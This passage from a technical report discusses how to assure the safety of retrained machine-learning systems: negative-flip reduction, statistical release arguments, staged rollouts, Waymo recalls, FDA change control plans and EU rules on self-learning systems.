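Here *r* is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong, so the penalty for departing from a right answer is six times the penalty for departing from a wrong one. They tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by training the same design twice.

| Method | Negative flips | New model's error rate | Parameters |
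|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 6.44% | 30.29% | 12 million |
| Ordinary distillation | 3.90% | 31.12% | 12 million |
| Focal distillation | 2.35% | 30.47% | 12 million |
| Old and new versions each an average of 16 networks | 1.70% | 25.98% | 187 million |

Focal distillation removed almost two-thirds of the flips, with a very small rise in errors. Averaging 16 networks produced fewer flips and fewer errors than focal distillation, but it needs about 16 times the computing power, which few vehicles can spare. Focal distillation is also sensitive to its weighting. Raising the weight from 5 to 20 increased flips to 6.94%, which is worse than no treatment. The penalty is the same for misreading a photograph of a dog as for missing a pedestrian. A maker of safety equipment would want heavier weights for hazardous cases, which these experiments did not include.

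The method helped much less when the new model had to learn additional categories. The same form of penalty then reduced flips only from 8.05% to 7.37%. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) addressed that case by also protecting the old model's lead over competing answers. On ImageNet with added categories, this reduced flips from 9.15% to 6.09% with almost the same overall error rate. A variant reduced flips slightly further, to 6.02%, but raised the error rate from 32.88% to 34.12%. This method requires training a second new model, without the protection, for the first to learn from.

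For language models, *MUSCLE* (2024) trains an adapter, a small add-on to the new model, to preserve what the old model got right. It reduced negative flips by 40% on multiple-choice tasks and 27% on summaries. This is useful, but more than half of the flips remained on both kinds of task, so the maker still has to compare the versions case by case.

Another approach is to keep the old model and send it the cases where the new one seems likely to regress. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied six language model updates and found no measure, such as low confidence, that identified those cases reliably across tasks. When they sent the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model, only one of the three examples they describe produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. The maker would also have to maintain two models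 and keep both approved.

### Frozen layers and small added modules

Freezing most of a network can make the analysis smaller if each task has its own final layers. Suppose a car's network has shared layers that process the image, followed by separate final layers for pedestrians and traffic lights. If engineers freeze the shared layers and the pedestrian layers and retrain only the traffic-light layers, the network calculates the pedestrian outputs the same way as before. An assessor can confirm this by comparing the files and replaying recorded images. In some designs, training also updates running averages of the data even when the weights are frozen, so engineers have to freeze those too.

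The drawback is that the traffic-light layers can use only what the shared layers already extract from the image. If the shared layers discard the detail that distinguishes a new kind of signal, retraining the traffic-light layers will not recover it.

Freezing gives no such guarantee when the retrained part feeds every output. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes all of a language model's original weights and trains small modules alongside them. Usama and Qadir used it to improve a model's answers to medical questions. The update changed 22.1% of the medical answers, but also 9.9% of the answers on other subjects. Average accuracy on those other subjects rose by 1.1 points, but the average alone would have hidden that 7.7% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Across their medical, legal and news-filing updates, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions were in the intended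 area.

For the same medical update, retraining every weight in very small steps changed 6.1% of unrelated answers, compared with 9.9% for the added modules. The number of weights engineers allow to change is therefore a poor guide to how far the effects will spread.

Anchoring, which adds a penalty whenever the new model departs from the old one on a separate set of unlabelled questions, worked much better. It reduced the unrelated changes from 9.9% to 3.3%, and to 1.4% with a stronger penalty. In a larger check on that model, the medical gain fell from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2. The anchor questions also had to resemble the questions being protected. For a small model trained on mathematics, multiple-choice anchors did little to preserve its written answers, while written anchors helped a good deal.

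Usama and Qadir require the developer to declare the intended area of change before training and publish a digital fingerprint of the declaration, so that nobody can redraw the boundary afterwards to fit the changes. A few hundred to a few thousand unlabelled cases are then enough to certify that at most 5% of decisions outside that area have changed. This is an advance over an informal promise, but 5% of 20,000 cases is still 1,000 changed decisions. The 5% limit is also an average, so it can hide changes concentrated in one group. One of their updates looked contained overall but completely changed the answers to one group of questions, and a retrained braking network could similarly fail on children at dusk.

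### Reusing formal proofs

For some properties, engineers can prove that a network behaves correctly on every input in a region, such as every version of an image darkened by up to 10%. Retraining invalidates the proof, because it holds only for the old weights. If the proof left some margin, however, it may be possible to extend it to the new weights.

Suppose the proof shows that a pedestrian's score exceeds the braking threshold by at least 0.3 everywhere in the region. If engineers can also prove that the old and new scores differ by at most 0.1 there, the new score must exceed the threshold by at least 0.2. Each reuse of the proof reduces the margin, so after two more updates of the same size none is left and the engineers need a new proof.

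Proving the 0.1 limit is the hard part. If a final layer has 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1 and each weight changes by at most 0.001, the output could move by as much as 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, which is more than three times the margin. The actual movement is usually far smaller because the changes partly cancel, but a proof has to cover the worst case. Analysing both versions of the network together can give a tighter limit because the calculation accounts for what they share.

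Engineers can also reuse the structure of the old proof. Verification programs often split a region into pieces until they can prove each piece separately, and the old list of pieces is a good starting point for the new version. This can save computing time, but the program still has to check every piece again. Frozen layers also help, because limits already proved for their outputs remain valid.

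These techniques are suited to small updates and to properties that engineers can write as formulas. Nobody has a formula for what a child looks like at dusk, so a proof about darkened images can support the case-by-case comparison but cannot replace it.

### Delta management

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose a broader scheme for robots, which they call delta management. It treats the approved condition of a robot as a region *B* and measures how far its present state *S* has moved from it:

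Δ = shortest distance from *S* to any point in *B*

The distance covers the model, its certified abilities, its performance at work and its surroundings. While the distance stays within an agreed tolerance, the robot keeps its permissions. Beyond that tolerance, the robot may lose some tasks, undergo a new evaluation or have its authorisation suspended. If only the surroundings have changed, Eide and Holt call for recertification or a revised description of where the robot may work, because its old approval no longer fits the place.

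Parts of this are sensible. A robot with a frozen model in a rearranged warehouse needs a different response from one whose model has changed. Eide and Holt also base a robot's permissions on its worst confirmed behaviour instead of its average, and when a confirmed failure leads to recertification, they add that failure to the tests. Both rules would help to prevent a regression like the one at dusk from being hidden by a good overall score.

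The central measurement is much weaker. Eide and Holt do not say how to combine quantities as different as a recognition score and a change in warehouse layout, and they acknowledge that the distance is underspecified. The distance is also zero anywhere inside *B*. If engineers defined *B* by an overall error rate of 2% or less, the new braking network would have a distance of zero despite its 150 negative flips. The scheme also uses a digital fingerprint of the weights, which can detect a change to the model but not its effects.

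No measured results support the scheme so far. Eide and Holt report no trials, simulations or false-alarm rates, and they have no data for setting the thresholds. They also leave open whether the mechanism that withdraws a robot's permissions is itself a safety function that needs a SIL, a question an assessor would raise immediately.

The closest evidence comes from the declared areas of Usama and Qadir, which show that engineers can measure departures from an approved version when the outputs are clear decisions. This evidence does not extend to open-ended conversation, where processing the requests in different batches was enough to change the substance of 11% to 21% of the responses. A monitor that compared responses would therefore report a departure even in an unchanged model.

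## Retesting and releasing an update

Engineers can compare versions on recorded cases to find situations that a retrained model handles worse than the old one. But serious accidents are too rare to show up in 20,000 test cases, so engineers can't use this comparison to estimate how often the new version will cause one. Direct evidence of that rate has to come from driving, and strictly speaking, it has to be collected again for each new version.

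### How much a clean record shows

Let *p* be the probability of a serious event in one trial, here one kilometre of driving. If the trials are independent, the chance of completing *n* of them without an event is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Engineers with a clean record want to know the largest *p* they cannot yet rule out. At 95% confidence, it is the value at which a record this clean would occur only 5% of the time:

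(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

p ≈ 3/n

A thousand trials without a failure therefore support a failure rate below about 3 in 1,000. If the target is at most one serious event per 100 million km, the new version must drive 300 million km without one. Strigini (2021) cites a similar calculation by RAND, a research organisation, which put the distance needed to show a match with the fatality rate of US drivers at 275 million miles, or 12.5 years of continuous driving for 100 vehicles at 25 miles an hour.

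A good car can fail this test. A car that exactly meets the target has a 5% chance of driving 300 million km without a serious event, and one that is ten times better still fails about a quarter of the time. After one event, the car needs about 474 million km in total to support the same claim.

The trials also have to resemble future use and be independent of each other. Trials from a thousand cars crossing the same icy bridge on one morning are not independent, because the cars share the same conditions. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, gives assessors a way to include their doubts about independence in the calculation.

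### A small fleet and a large one

The table applies the rule to the two fleets from the data-collection example, assuming that each releases a new version every two weeks.

| | 10,000 vehicles | 1 million vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Distance per day | 0.5 million km | 50 million km |
| Time to drive 300 million km | 600 days | 6 days |
| Distance before the next release | 7 million km | 700 million km |
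| Serious events before the next release, if the version just meets the target | 0.07 | 7 |
| The same, if it is ten times worse | 0.7 | 70 |

The small fleet never drives far enough to show that a version meets the target, because the count starts again with each update. Two weeks without a serious event show only that the rate is probably no higher than one per 2.3 million km, which is about 43 times the target rate. A version with ten times the target rate would have about an even chance of being replaced with no serious events on its record.

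The large fleet can finish the test in six days, but it does so by exposing the public to the version being tested. If that version were ten times worse than the target, the fleet would have about five serious events a day, and the maker would notice the problem quickly only because people had been hurt.

### The limit at aviation's failure rates

No fleet is large enough to demonstrate that a system meets aviation's targets. At 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the rule requires three billion hours without a failure, which is 300 times what the 100 aircraft in Rushby's example fly in their service life. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, one copy would run for over a million years before its first failure, and ten thousand copies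 running at once would take 114 years to produce one.

Even if developers extrapolate the improvement from each repair, reaching the target can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli tested this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as the programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program. Retraining is worse because nothing guarantees a steady trend.

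### Starting from a prior belief

Engineers usually know something about a new version before driving it. Bayesian methods use that knowledge to set a prior probability for a claim, then update the probability as evidence arrives. Strigini, Bishop, Zhao and their colleagues developed a form called conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies and then assumes the worst case consistent with them.

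Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the new version is 100 times better than the target, and claims nothing else. The worst case puts the other 10% just above the target. The odds in favour of the version are then 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Clean driving raises the odds at a rate set by the difference between the two possible failure rates, so the distance needed is

n = ln(19/9) ÷ (10⁻⁸ − 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 75.5 million km

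*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) gives the same figure for the same assumptions. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) reports that the prior reduces the requirement for RAND's target from 275 million miles to 69 million.

The small fleet would then need 151 days instead of 600, which is still far more than two weeks. Two clean weeks raise confidence only from 90% to 90.6%. Nearly all of that confidence comes from the prior, and a prior this strong is hard to justify for a neural network. Strigini (2025) illustrates how much a little doubt matters. If a safety argument gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁷, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and the true figure is 10⁻², the overall failure probability is about 10⁻³.

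### Carrying evidence over from the old version

IEC 61508 accepts evidence from past use only for an identical system in identical conditions, and Salako and colleagues note that this could seem too harsh. A small change can ruin a system's reliability, but it rarely does, so the old version's record should still count as some evidence. How much depends on what the engineers can justify about the change.

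The simplest assumption is that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, work out what it supports. If the old failure rate is known to be *r* and the engineers have confidence *c* in the assumption, the worst-case expected rate for the new version is

c × r + (1 − c)

With *r* at one per 100 million km and *c* at 99%, this comes to about one failure every 100 km. Nearly all of that rate comes from the remaining 1%, which in the worst case is the probability that the car fails on every kilometre. A short run without failures removes most of that possibility. By the same method, a million kilometres without failures lower the worst-case expected rate to about 1.4 per 100 million km, and the small fleet drives that far in two days.

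This doesn't solve the small fleet's problem, because its engineers replaced the old version after two weeks as well and so don't know its failure rate. The argument suits a maker that kept one version in service for years and then changed it once.

Littlewood and colleagues show that using the engineers' beliefs about the old version as the prior for the new one can be too optimistic, even when the new version is certainly better. Suppose the engineers thought there was a 10% chance that the old software failed once in 100 uses, and the update would have cut that failure rate to once in 10,000. A thousand uses without a failure would practically rule out the old rate but leave the new one about 9% likely, because rarer failures are harder to detect. Engineers who reused the old prior would therefore become confident too soon.

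Beyond some point, more clean runs of the old version can reduce confidence in the new one. In one calculation by Salako and colleagues, confidence in the new version peaked after roughly 500 million clean runs of the old one and then fell. Assuming that the new version is probably no worse leaves open the possibility that it is bad in exactly the cases where the old one was excellent. That possibility gets more weight as the old version's apparent quality increases.

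*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) avoids this with a stronger assumption, called unconditional improvement. The engineers must believe, with a stated probability, that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, however safe the old one was. More good experience with the old version then always adds to confidence in the new one, but before the new version has driven anywhere, it cannot raise that confidence above the engineers' confidence in the improvement.

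This assumption is plausible when an independent safety monitor is added to an otherwise unchanged car, because the new car should fail only in situations where the old one also failed. It is much less plausible for a retrained network, which gets some cases wrong that the old network got right (negative flips), even if it improves on average.

A maker could instead cite its release history. By the 3/*n* rule, about 60 releases in a row with no loss of safety would support 95% confidence that the next one is no less safe, provided it resembles the others. At one release every two weeks, that takes more than two years. The maker would also have to know that none of the 60 was less safe, which it could not establish for any single release. The old record of a frequently retrained network is therefore useful background but can't replace most of the new evidence.

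### The release procedure

Nobody can prove the accident rate before release, so a maker has to find as many faults as possible beforehand and limit the harm from the rest.

| Step | What the engineers do | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test suite | Run the same recorded cases on every version, including past failures | A new error that breaks a safety requirement |
| Simulation | Drive through rare events with road users who react | More collisions or near misses than the old version had |
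| Shadow comparison | Log the candidate's outputs on real roads without acting on them | Disagreements in which reviewers judge the candidate dangerous |
| Rollback rehearsal | Install the candidate on test vehicles and return them to the old version | Any vehicle that fails to return |
| Small first group | Release to about 1% of vehicles, chosen at random across regions | A limit set in advance |
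| Wider release | Enlarge the group in stages | The same limits, recalculated for the longer distance |

The fixed suite gives comparable results from one version to the next, but it doesn't replace the separate random test set.

The first vehicles to receive an update have to represent the fleet. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict winter safety, and a single test vehicle cannot sample every region. A maker may still start with easy roads or specially trained drivers because that is safer, but the results then apply only to those conditions.

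### Stop conditions

Accidents are too rare to be the only stop condition. A first group of 100 cars drives about 35,000 km in a week, and at the target rate it would average 0.00035 serious events in that time. Engineers also need to watch for something more frequent, such as hard braking for no reason.

Suppose the old version brakes needlessly once per 5,000 km, so the first group should do so about seven times in a week. The engineers decide to stop if the count reaches 14. If the new version is no worse, they will stop by chance only about 1% of the time. If the rate has tripled, they will stop about 96% of the time, but if it has doubled, they will stop only slightly more than half the time. A longer trial or a larger group would detect smaller changes.

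Needless braking is also only an indirect measure of danger, and a version that never brakes would score perfectly on it. The engineers should set a second limit for braking too late, and stop the rollout after any serious collision the software may have caused. They should set these rules before release, because people who have worked on an update for months can easily find reasons to excuse a bad first week.

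The recorder must collect enough detail for the limits to work. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) finds that logs which record a failure but not its type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to be cautious. The paper describes logging each decision with the software version and the inputs behind it. If a car braked and no collision followed, engineers need those inputs to work out whether it would have hit something without braking.

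### How quickly to widen the release

Bishop and colleagues give a method for pacing the growth of a fleet, and a maker can adapt it to an update. Suppose an assessor is 92% sure that a version has no fault that could cause a mishap. After any amount of mishap-free driving, the assessor can then be about 95% confident that the next five times as much driving will also be free of mishaps.

If 1% of the fleet drives for a week without a mishap, the rule allows 5% to drive the next week. The total distance driven is then six times the first week's, which allows 30% to drive in the third week. After that, the whole fleet can drive for almost two weeks. Full release therefore begins after three weeks, which is longer than a two-week release cycle.

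The rule depends on the software and its use staying the same, and a single mishap removes the confidence built up so far. Bishop and colleagues think a strong belief that the software has no faults is plausible for a simple safety system in a mine or factory, but not generally for a car on public roads. For such a car, they suggest using the approach only as an approximation during early, limited operation. It could suit the small fleet, where a version that meets the target would have a serious event about every 200 days. The large fleet would have one every two days even if the version met the target, so its engineers have to compare event rates.

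### Rollback

A maker should keep the old version on the vehicle, because a car with a faulty update may also have lost its data connection. The old version has to work with the current maps, sensor settings and stored data, any of which the update may have changed. The vehicle needs to be parked safely before it switches back. Rehearsing the switch on test vehicles is the only convincing way to check that all this works.

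Rolling back an update doesn't help if the old version has the same fault. The maker can then restrict where or when the vehicles operate, as Waymo did in spring 2026 when its software could slow for standing water on faster roads but still drive into it. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems. By 20 April, it had tightened the weather restrictions and updated the maps on all of them, while the permanent remedy was still in development.

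### The school bus recall

In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 driving systems because its robotaxis could drive past stopped school buses. The recall notice (Waymo, 2025) covers software from the driverless release of 20 August 2025 until the first corrected release on 5 November. If the August release introduced the fault, it was in service for 77 days.

The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that an NHTSA investigation documented the fault on public roads in Atlanta and Austin, where Waymo robotaxis passed stopped buses with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo reported no collisions and said it had fully deployed the corrected software by 17 November 2025.

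On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the update had worked. Most of the reported incidents had occurred after 17 November 2025. This is strong evidence that the update did not eliminate the problem, but it does not prove that the update was useless, since the later period was much longer and people may have been watching more closely.

Another type of error seems to have returned. In June 2026 NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a recall of 3,871 Waymo driving systems that could enter closed freeway construction zones. At the end of November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported recalls of all 4,488 vehicles, partly for entering closed freeway lanes. The two faults may have different causes.

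Engineers should measure testing of a correction like the one for school buses by the number of stopped buses the vehicle meets, not by total distance, because most kilometres contain none. If the faulty version failed to stop for one in every 1,000, they would need about 3,000 correct stops in a row to show, at 95% confidence, that the new version was better.

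## Getting later updates approved in advance

Most safety laws require a new approval when a change could affect safety or alter the product's purpose, so a maker may not be allowed to release an update even if it passes every test. This is awkward for a maker that retrains often. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) reports that the FDA took a median of 170.5 days to decide on ordinary applications for AI medical devices, long enough for a maker with a two-week release cycle to produce 12 versions.

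Some regulators let manufacturers agree on future changes, and the tests each change must pass, at the first approval. This usually means approval for a series of frozen models, each tested before release. Permission to learn in service would go further, because the product would change itself without anyone examining the result first. One plan could contain both, so an engineer should check what a given approval allows.

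### The FDA's three-part plan

The FDA generally requires a new submission when a change affects a medical device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The agency proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, in 2019, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, Congress authorised it in 2022. A maker can choose to include a plan for later changes in its application for the device, and the FDA reviews the device and the plan together. The maker can then make those changes without another submission.

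The agency issued its final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the August 2025 version that replaced it. Makers should now work from the newer version, which has the same three parts. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains them as follows.

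The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the device should reach after it. The FDA recommends keeping the list to a small number of specific changes, such as retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from new makes of scanner, or improving results for one group within the original patient population. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether every device will get the same update, and whether people or software will put it into effect.

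The modification protocol describes how the maker will collect and label data, then retrain, test and release the model. It includes pass marks that the maker sets in advance. Developers must not have access to the test data, which should generally come from different hospitals than the training data.

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others. It serves a similar purpose to the change impact analysis in IEC 61508, but the maker writes it before the new training data exist. TR 5469 left open how to analyse such a change in advance. Under the FDA's approach, the maker analyses the kind of change beforehand, and the actual change must then pass a test with a fixed pass mark.

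The FDA identifies the plan by title and version number in the letter that authorises the device. In a webinar on the agency's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials said that a device should have only one authorised plan. The maker normally needs a new submission to alter the plan or make any other significant change to the device. After a significant change to the device, the maker must also get the plan authorised again for the changed version. If the maker departs from the plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seize it or go to court.

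### A plan for one imaging device

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The agency uses letters in place of performance figures, so suppose the original version finds 90% of misplaced tubes (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 90% of well-placed ones (its specificity).

The plan allows the maker to retrain the model on new X-rays to raise its sensitivity. The protocol sets aside 1,000 images of misplaced tubes and 2,000 of well-placed ones. The maker may release a retrained version only if the test shows, with a 95% confidence interval, that

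- sensitivity is higher than the original's;
- specificity is less than 2 percentage points below the original's;
- sensitivity on images from portable X-ray machines is less than 5 points below the original's.

As in McNemar's test, what counts is the cases where exactly one version is right. If the new version fixes *f* errors and introduces *b* negative flips among *n* cases, then

change = (f − b) ÷ n

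margin of error = 1.96 × √(f + b − (f − b)²/n) ÷ n

The first retrained version gives these results.

| Measure | Cases | Fixed | Newly wrong | Change, in points | 95% interval | Lower end must exceed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | +3.0 | +1.4 to +4.6 | 0 | Pass |
| Specificity | 2,000 | 40 | 50 | −0.5 | −1.4 to +0.4 | −2 | Pass |
| Sensitivity, portable machines | 200 | 6 | 10 | −2.0 | −5.9 to +1.9 | −5 | Fail |

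The maker cannot release this version, although it finds 30 more misplaced tubes overall. The measured loss on portable machines is only 2 points, but 200 cases are too few to rule out a loss of more than 5. Under the FDA's guidance, the maker records the failure and abandons the change. It may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan, so it can't keep adding images until the result improves.

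Suppose the maker then trains another version with more images from portable machines. This one fixes 10 errors in the portable group and introduces 4, a gain of 3 points with an interval from −0.6 to +6.6. If it also passes the other two tests, the maker can release it, update the label and tell users, all without a new submission.

The same maker might use its X-rays to teach the model to recognise a collapsed lung. The FDA gives this as an example of a change that needs a new submission because the plan does not mention it, even if the new function is as accurate as the old one. A change listed in the plan will probably also need a new submission if the maker does not follow the protocol, for example by having two radiologists decide the right answer for each image when the protocol says three.

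Comparing each update with the original version limits how far small losses can add up. If each update only had to be close to the one before, specificity could fall by half a point every time and be 5 points lower after ten updates. If each were compared with the original on these 2,000 images, at least one of the first three such updates would fail. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and its immediate predecessor.

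*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under a plan much like this. The update was to *Fibresolve*, imaging software that helps to diagnose a lung-scarring disease, and the FDA had authorised the plan with the original device. The retrained version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing, and the makers had to show that performance had not dropped by more than an allowed margin in any subgroup. The device stayed locked between versions.

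### How many plans there are

Few makers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The share may be rising. Innolitics found references to plans in 12 of the 86 authorisations of the second quarter of 2026, although the FDA had cleared one of those plans earlier.

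*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* gives a much larger total of 170 devices up to April 2026. This covers all FDA specialties and seems to include devices without AI, since the 2022 law allows a plan for any device. In radiology, the paper reports 34 AI devices with plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. For 9 of the 34, the FDA's database did not match the device's public summary, so all these counts are approximate.

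The speed of the alternative may be one reason for the low numbers. Makers can submit some changes to their own devices through a shorter procedure, the Special 510(k), and Innolitics found that the FDA decided these in a median of 29 days. A maker that updates once a year may prefer to wait a month rather than negotiate a plan for changes it can't yet describe well.

### Whether a plan can allow learning on the device

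The FDA's guidance covers continuous learning, meaning changes that software puts into effect automatically. The agency says plans for such changes are more complex but that it will consider them, and that it may help if the maker sets "boundaries or guardrails" on what the updates can change. It urges makers to discuss automatic or site-specific updates with its reviewers before applying. The protocol should also explain how the maker will monitor the updates, and the FDA asks whether the maker will have criteria for rolling them back.

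There is no clear public example of an authorised plan that lets a device retrain itself in use. *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for supervising medical AI, states that devices on sale are still generally locked and that even changes within an authorised plan need controlled validation. Adaptive insulin controllers are not an example, because the FDA cleared the adaptive algorithm itself and their makers did not have to present each adjustment as a new version.

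The agency was still working on the details a year after the first guidance. In *FDA Perspective*, a presentation on generative AI for mental health, Guerrieri (2025) listed questions to consider, including what guardrails automatic updates need, how makers will monitor performance, and how labels can keep up when the software changes by itself. A maker who proposes on-device learning will therefore have to help settle these questions for its own product. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that an authorised plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

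Based on the worked example, an automatic plan might have the device retrain itself overnight, run the sealed test and install the new weights only if they passed all three rules. But a test set stored in every hospital's device would be difficult to keep secret from the training process, and nightly use would soon make its results unreliable. If 20 retrained versions were no more sensitive than the original, each would have about a 2.5% chance of passing the first rule by luck. If their results were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one passed.

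### Makers as their own examiners

The same arithmetic applies to a maker that tries 20 versions in its laboratory, which is one reason critics object that these plans let makers assess their own work. The FDA approves the test and the passing score, but the maker runs the test, scores it and files the result in its own records. When the maker later applies for another change, it summarises the earlier changes, and the FDA does not intend to review again whether those were adequate.

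The FDA's experience gives the objection some force. In April 2026 it rejected a petition from the company Harrison.ai to exempt several kinds of radiology software from review under certain conditions. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency had put on hold every application in one product category over several years. Each time, the reasons included problems with the performance tests or their results, and many of the makers had won authorisation for similar products before. If experienced makers regularly submit inadequate tests to a reviewer, some will presumably run inadequate tests when no reviewer will see them.

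Yet the FDA recommended change control plans to the petitioner, Harrison.ai, as a better way to reach some of its aims. Harrison.ai's proposal would have let makers judge for themselves what a product's risks required, and the Radiological Society of North America objected that entirely new products could have reached patients without review. With a change control plan, the FDA has already reviewed the original device, the test method and the limits of each change. A maker that has to set the rule for portable X-ray machines in advance cannot drop it after seeing the −5.9.

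Other safeguards are the sealed test data, the recorded failures, the labels that show users what changed, and the legal penalties for departing from the plan. These make cheating risky, but they depend on someone eventually looking at the records. It would be safer if an independent laboratory held the test images and reported only whether a version passed, but the guidance does not require this.

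Monitoring after release is the weakest safeguard. The petition argued that radiologists would readily notice if performance got worse, but the FDA disagreed. In breast screening, for example, a doctor often needs a biopsy to find out whether the software was right. *AEGIS* adds that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline, because it is not a reportable event. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found no continuous performance monitoring in the plans' public summaries, and no stated level of drift that would trigger retraining. Makers may have agreed on such measures with the FDA privately, but hospitals can't check them.

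### Other countries' rules for medical devices

*Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* explains that China's regulator does not allow adaptive learning while a device is in use. A change to the algorithm normally counts as major and needs a new submission. Retraining on new data counts as minor unless performance differs by a statistically significant amount from the last registered version. The tube detector's gain of 3 points is significant, so the improvement that the American plan was written to allow would count as a major change in China.

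*A decade of review in global regulation and research* reports that Japan's regulator, like China's, tends to approve locked versions. The idea of agreeing changes in advance is still spreading. According to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, an international forum of device regulators has finalised a document on how its members could introduce plans for pre-approving changes.

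### Learning systems under the EU's AI Act

Unlike most of these laws, the EU's AI Act expressly provides for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the EU's check that a product meets the law, after any "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance, or else changes its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, Article 43(4) adds that changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

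A learning system could therefore change its weights without a new assessment each time, provided that the results stay within what the provider described. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed this description must be, and treats the FDA's plan as the most developed model available. A statement that "accuracy may vary" would hardly count as determining a change in advance. Numerical limits like those for the tube detector would be much easier to defend.

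Article 15(4) also requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and to deal with any such feedback loops. Suppose the tube detector learned from radiologists' reports. A busy radiologist who trusts the software might accept a wrong result, and the software would then learn from its own error as if it were correct. The maker could reduce the risk by using only reports that radiologists wrote before they saw the software's result.

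The Act originally applied these requirements from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A maker should confirm these dates in the current consolidated text.

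A medical device permitted under the AI Act must also satisfy the EU's Medical Device Regulation. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* finds no explicit provision in that regulation for approving algorithms that learn after sale, and suggests that makers may freeze their models as a result. The EU is considering a reform that includes change control plans. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* argues that these plans would cover anticipated changes but not the open-ended adaptation of a model that keeps learning from new cases. It also reports that the European Parliament and Council rejected a proposal that could have reduced the overlap between the two laws.

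### "Self-evolving" machines

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires makers to involve an independent assessment body in certifying safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, and machines with such systems built in. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so the maker of a frozen network should ask the assessment body early whether it considers the product covered.

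The Regulation sets limits on machines whose behaviour evolves. The maker's risk assessment must cover the behaviour the machine is intended to develop later. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The maker must also establish the limits of the safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase.

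A packaging robot could thus learn a faster route between two conveyors if a fixed safety system kept it inside its area and stopped it when a person came close. The robot that retrains its own distance-estimating network during the shift would be much harder to approve, because an update could create the hazard. Its maker would have to show that no update could lead to a late stop. This is the same unsolved verification problem as under IEC 61508, and a list of planned changes does not help solve it.

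### Vehicle software and aircraft changes

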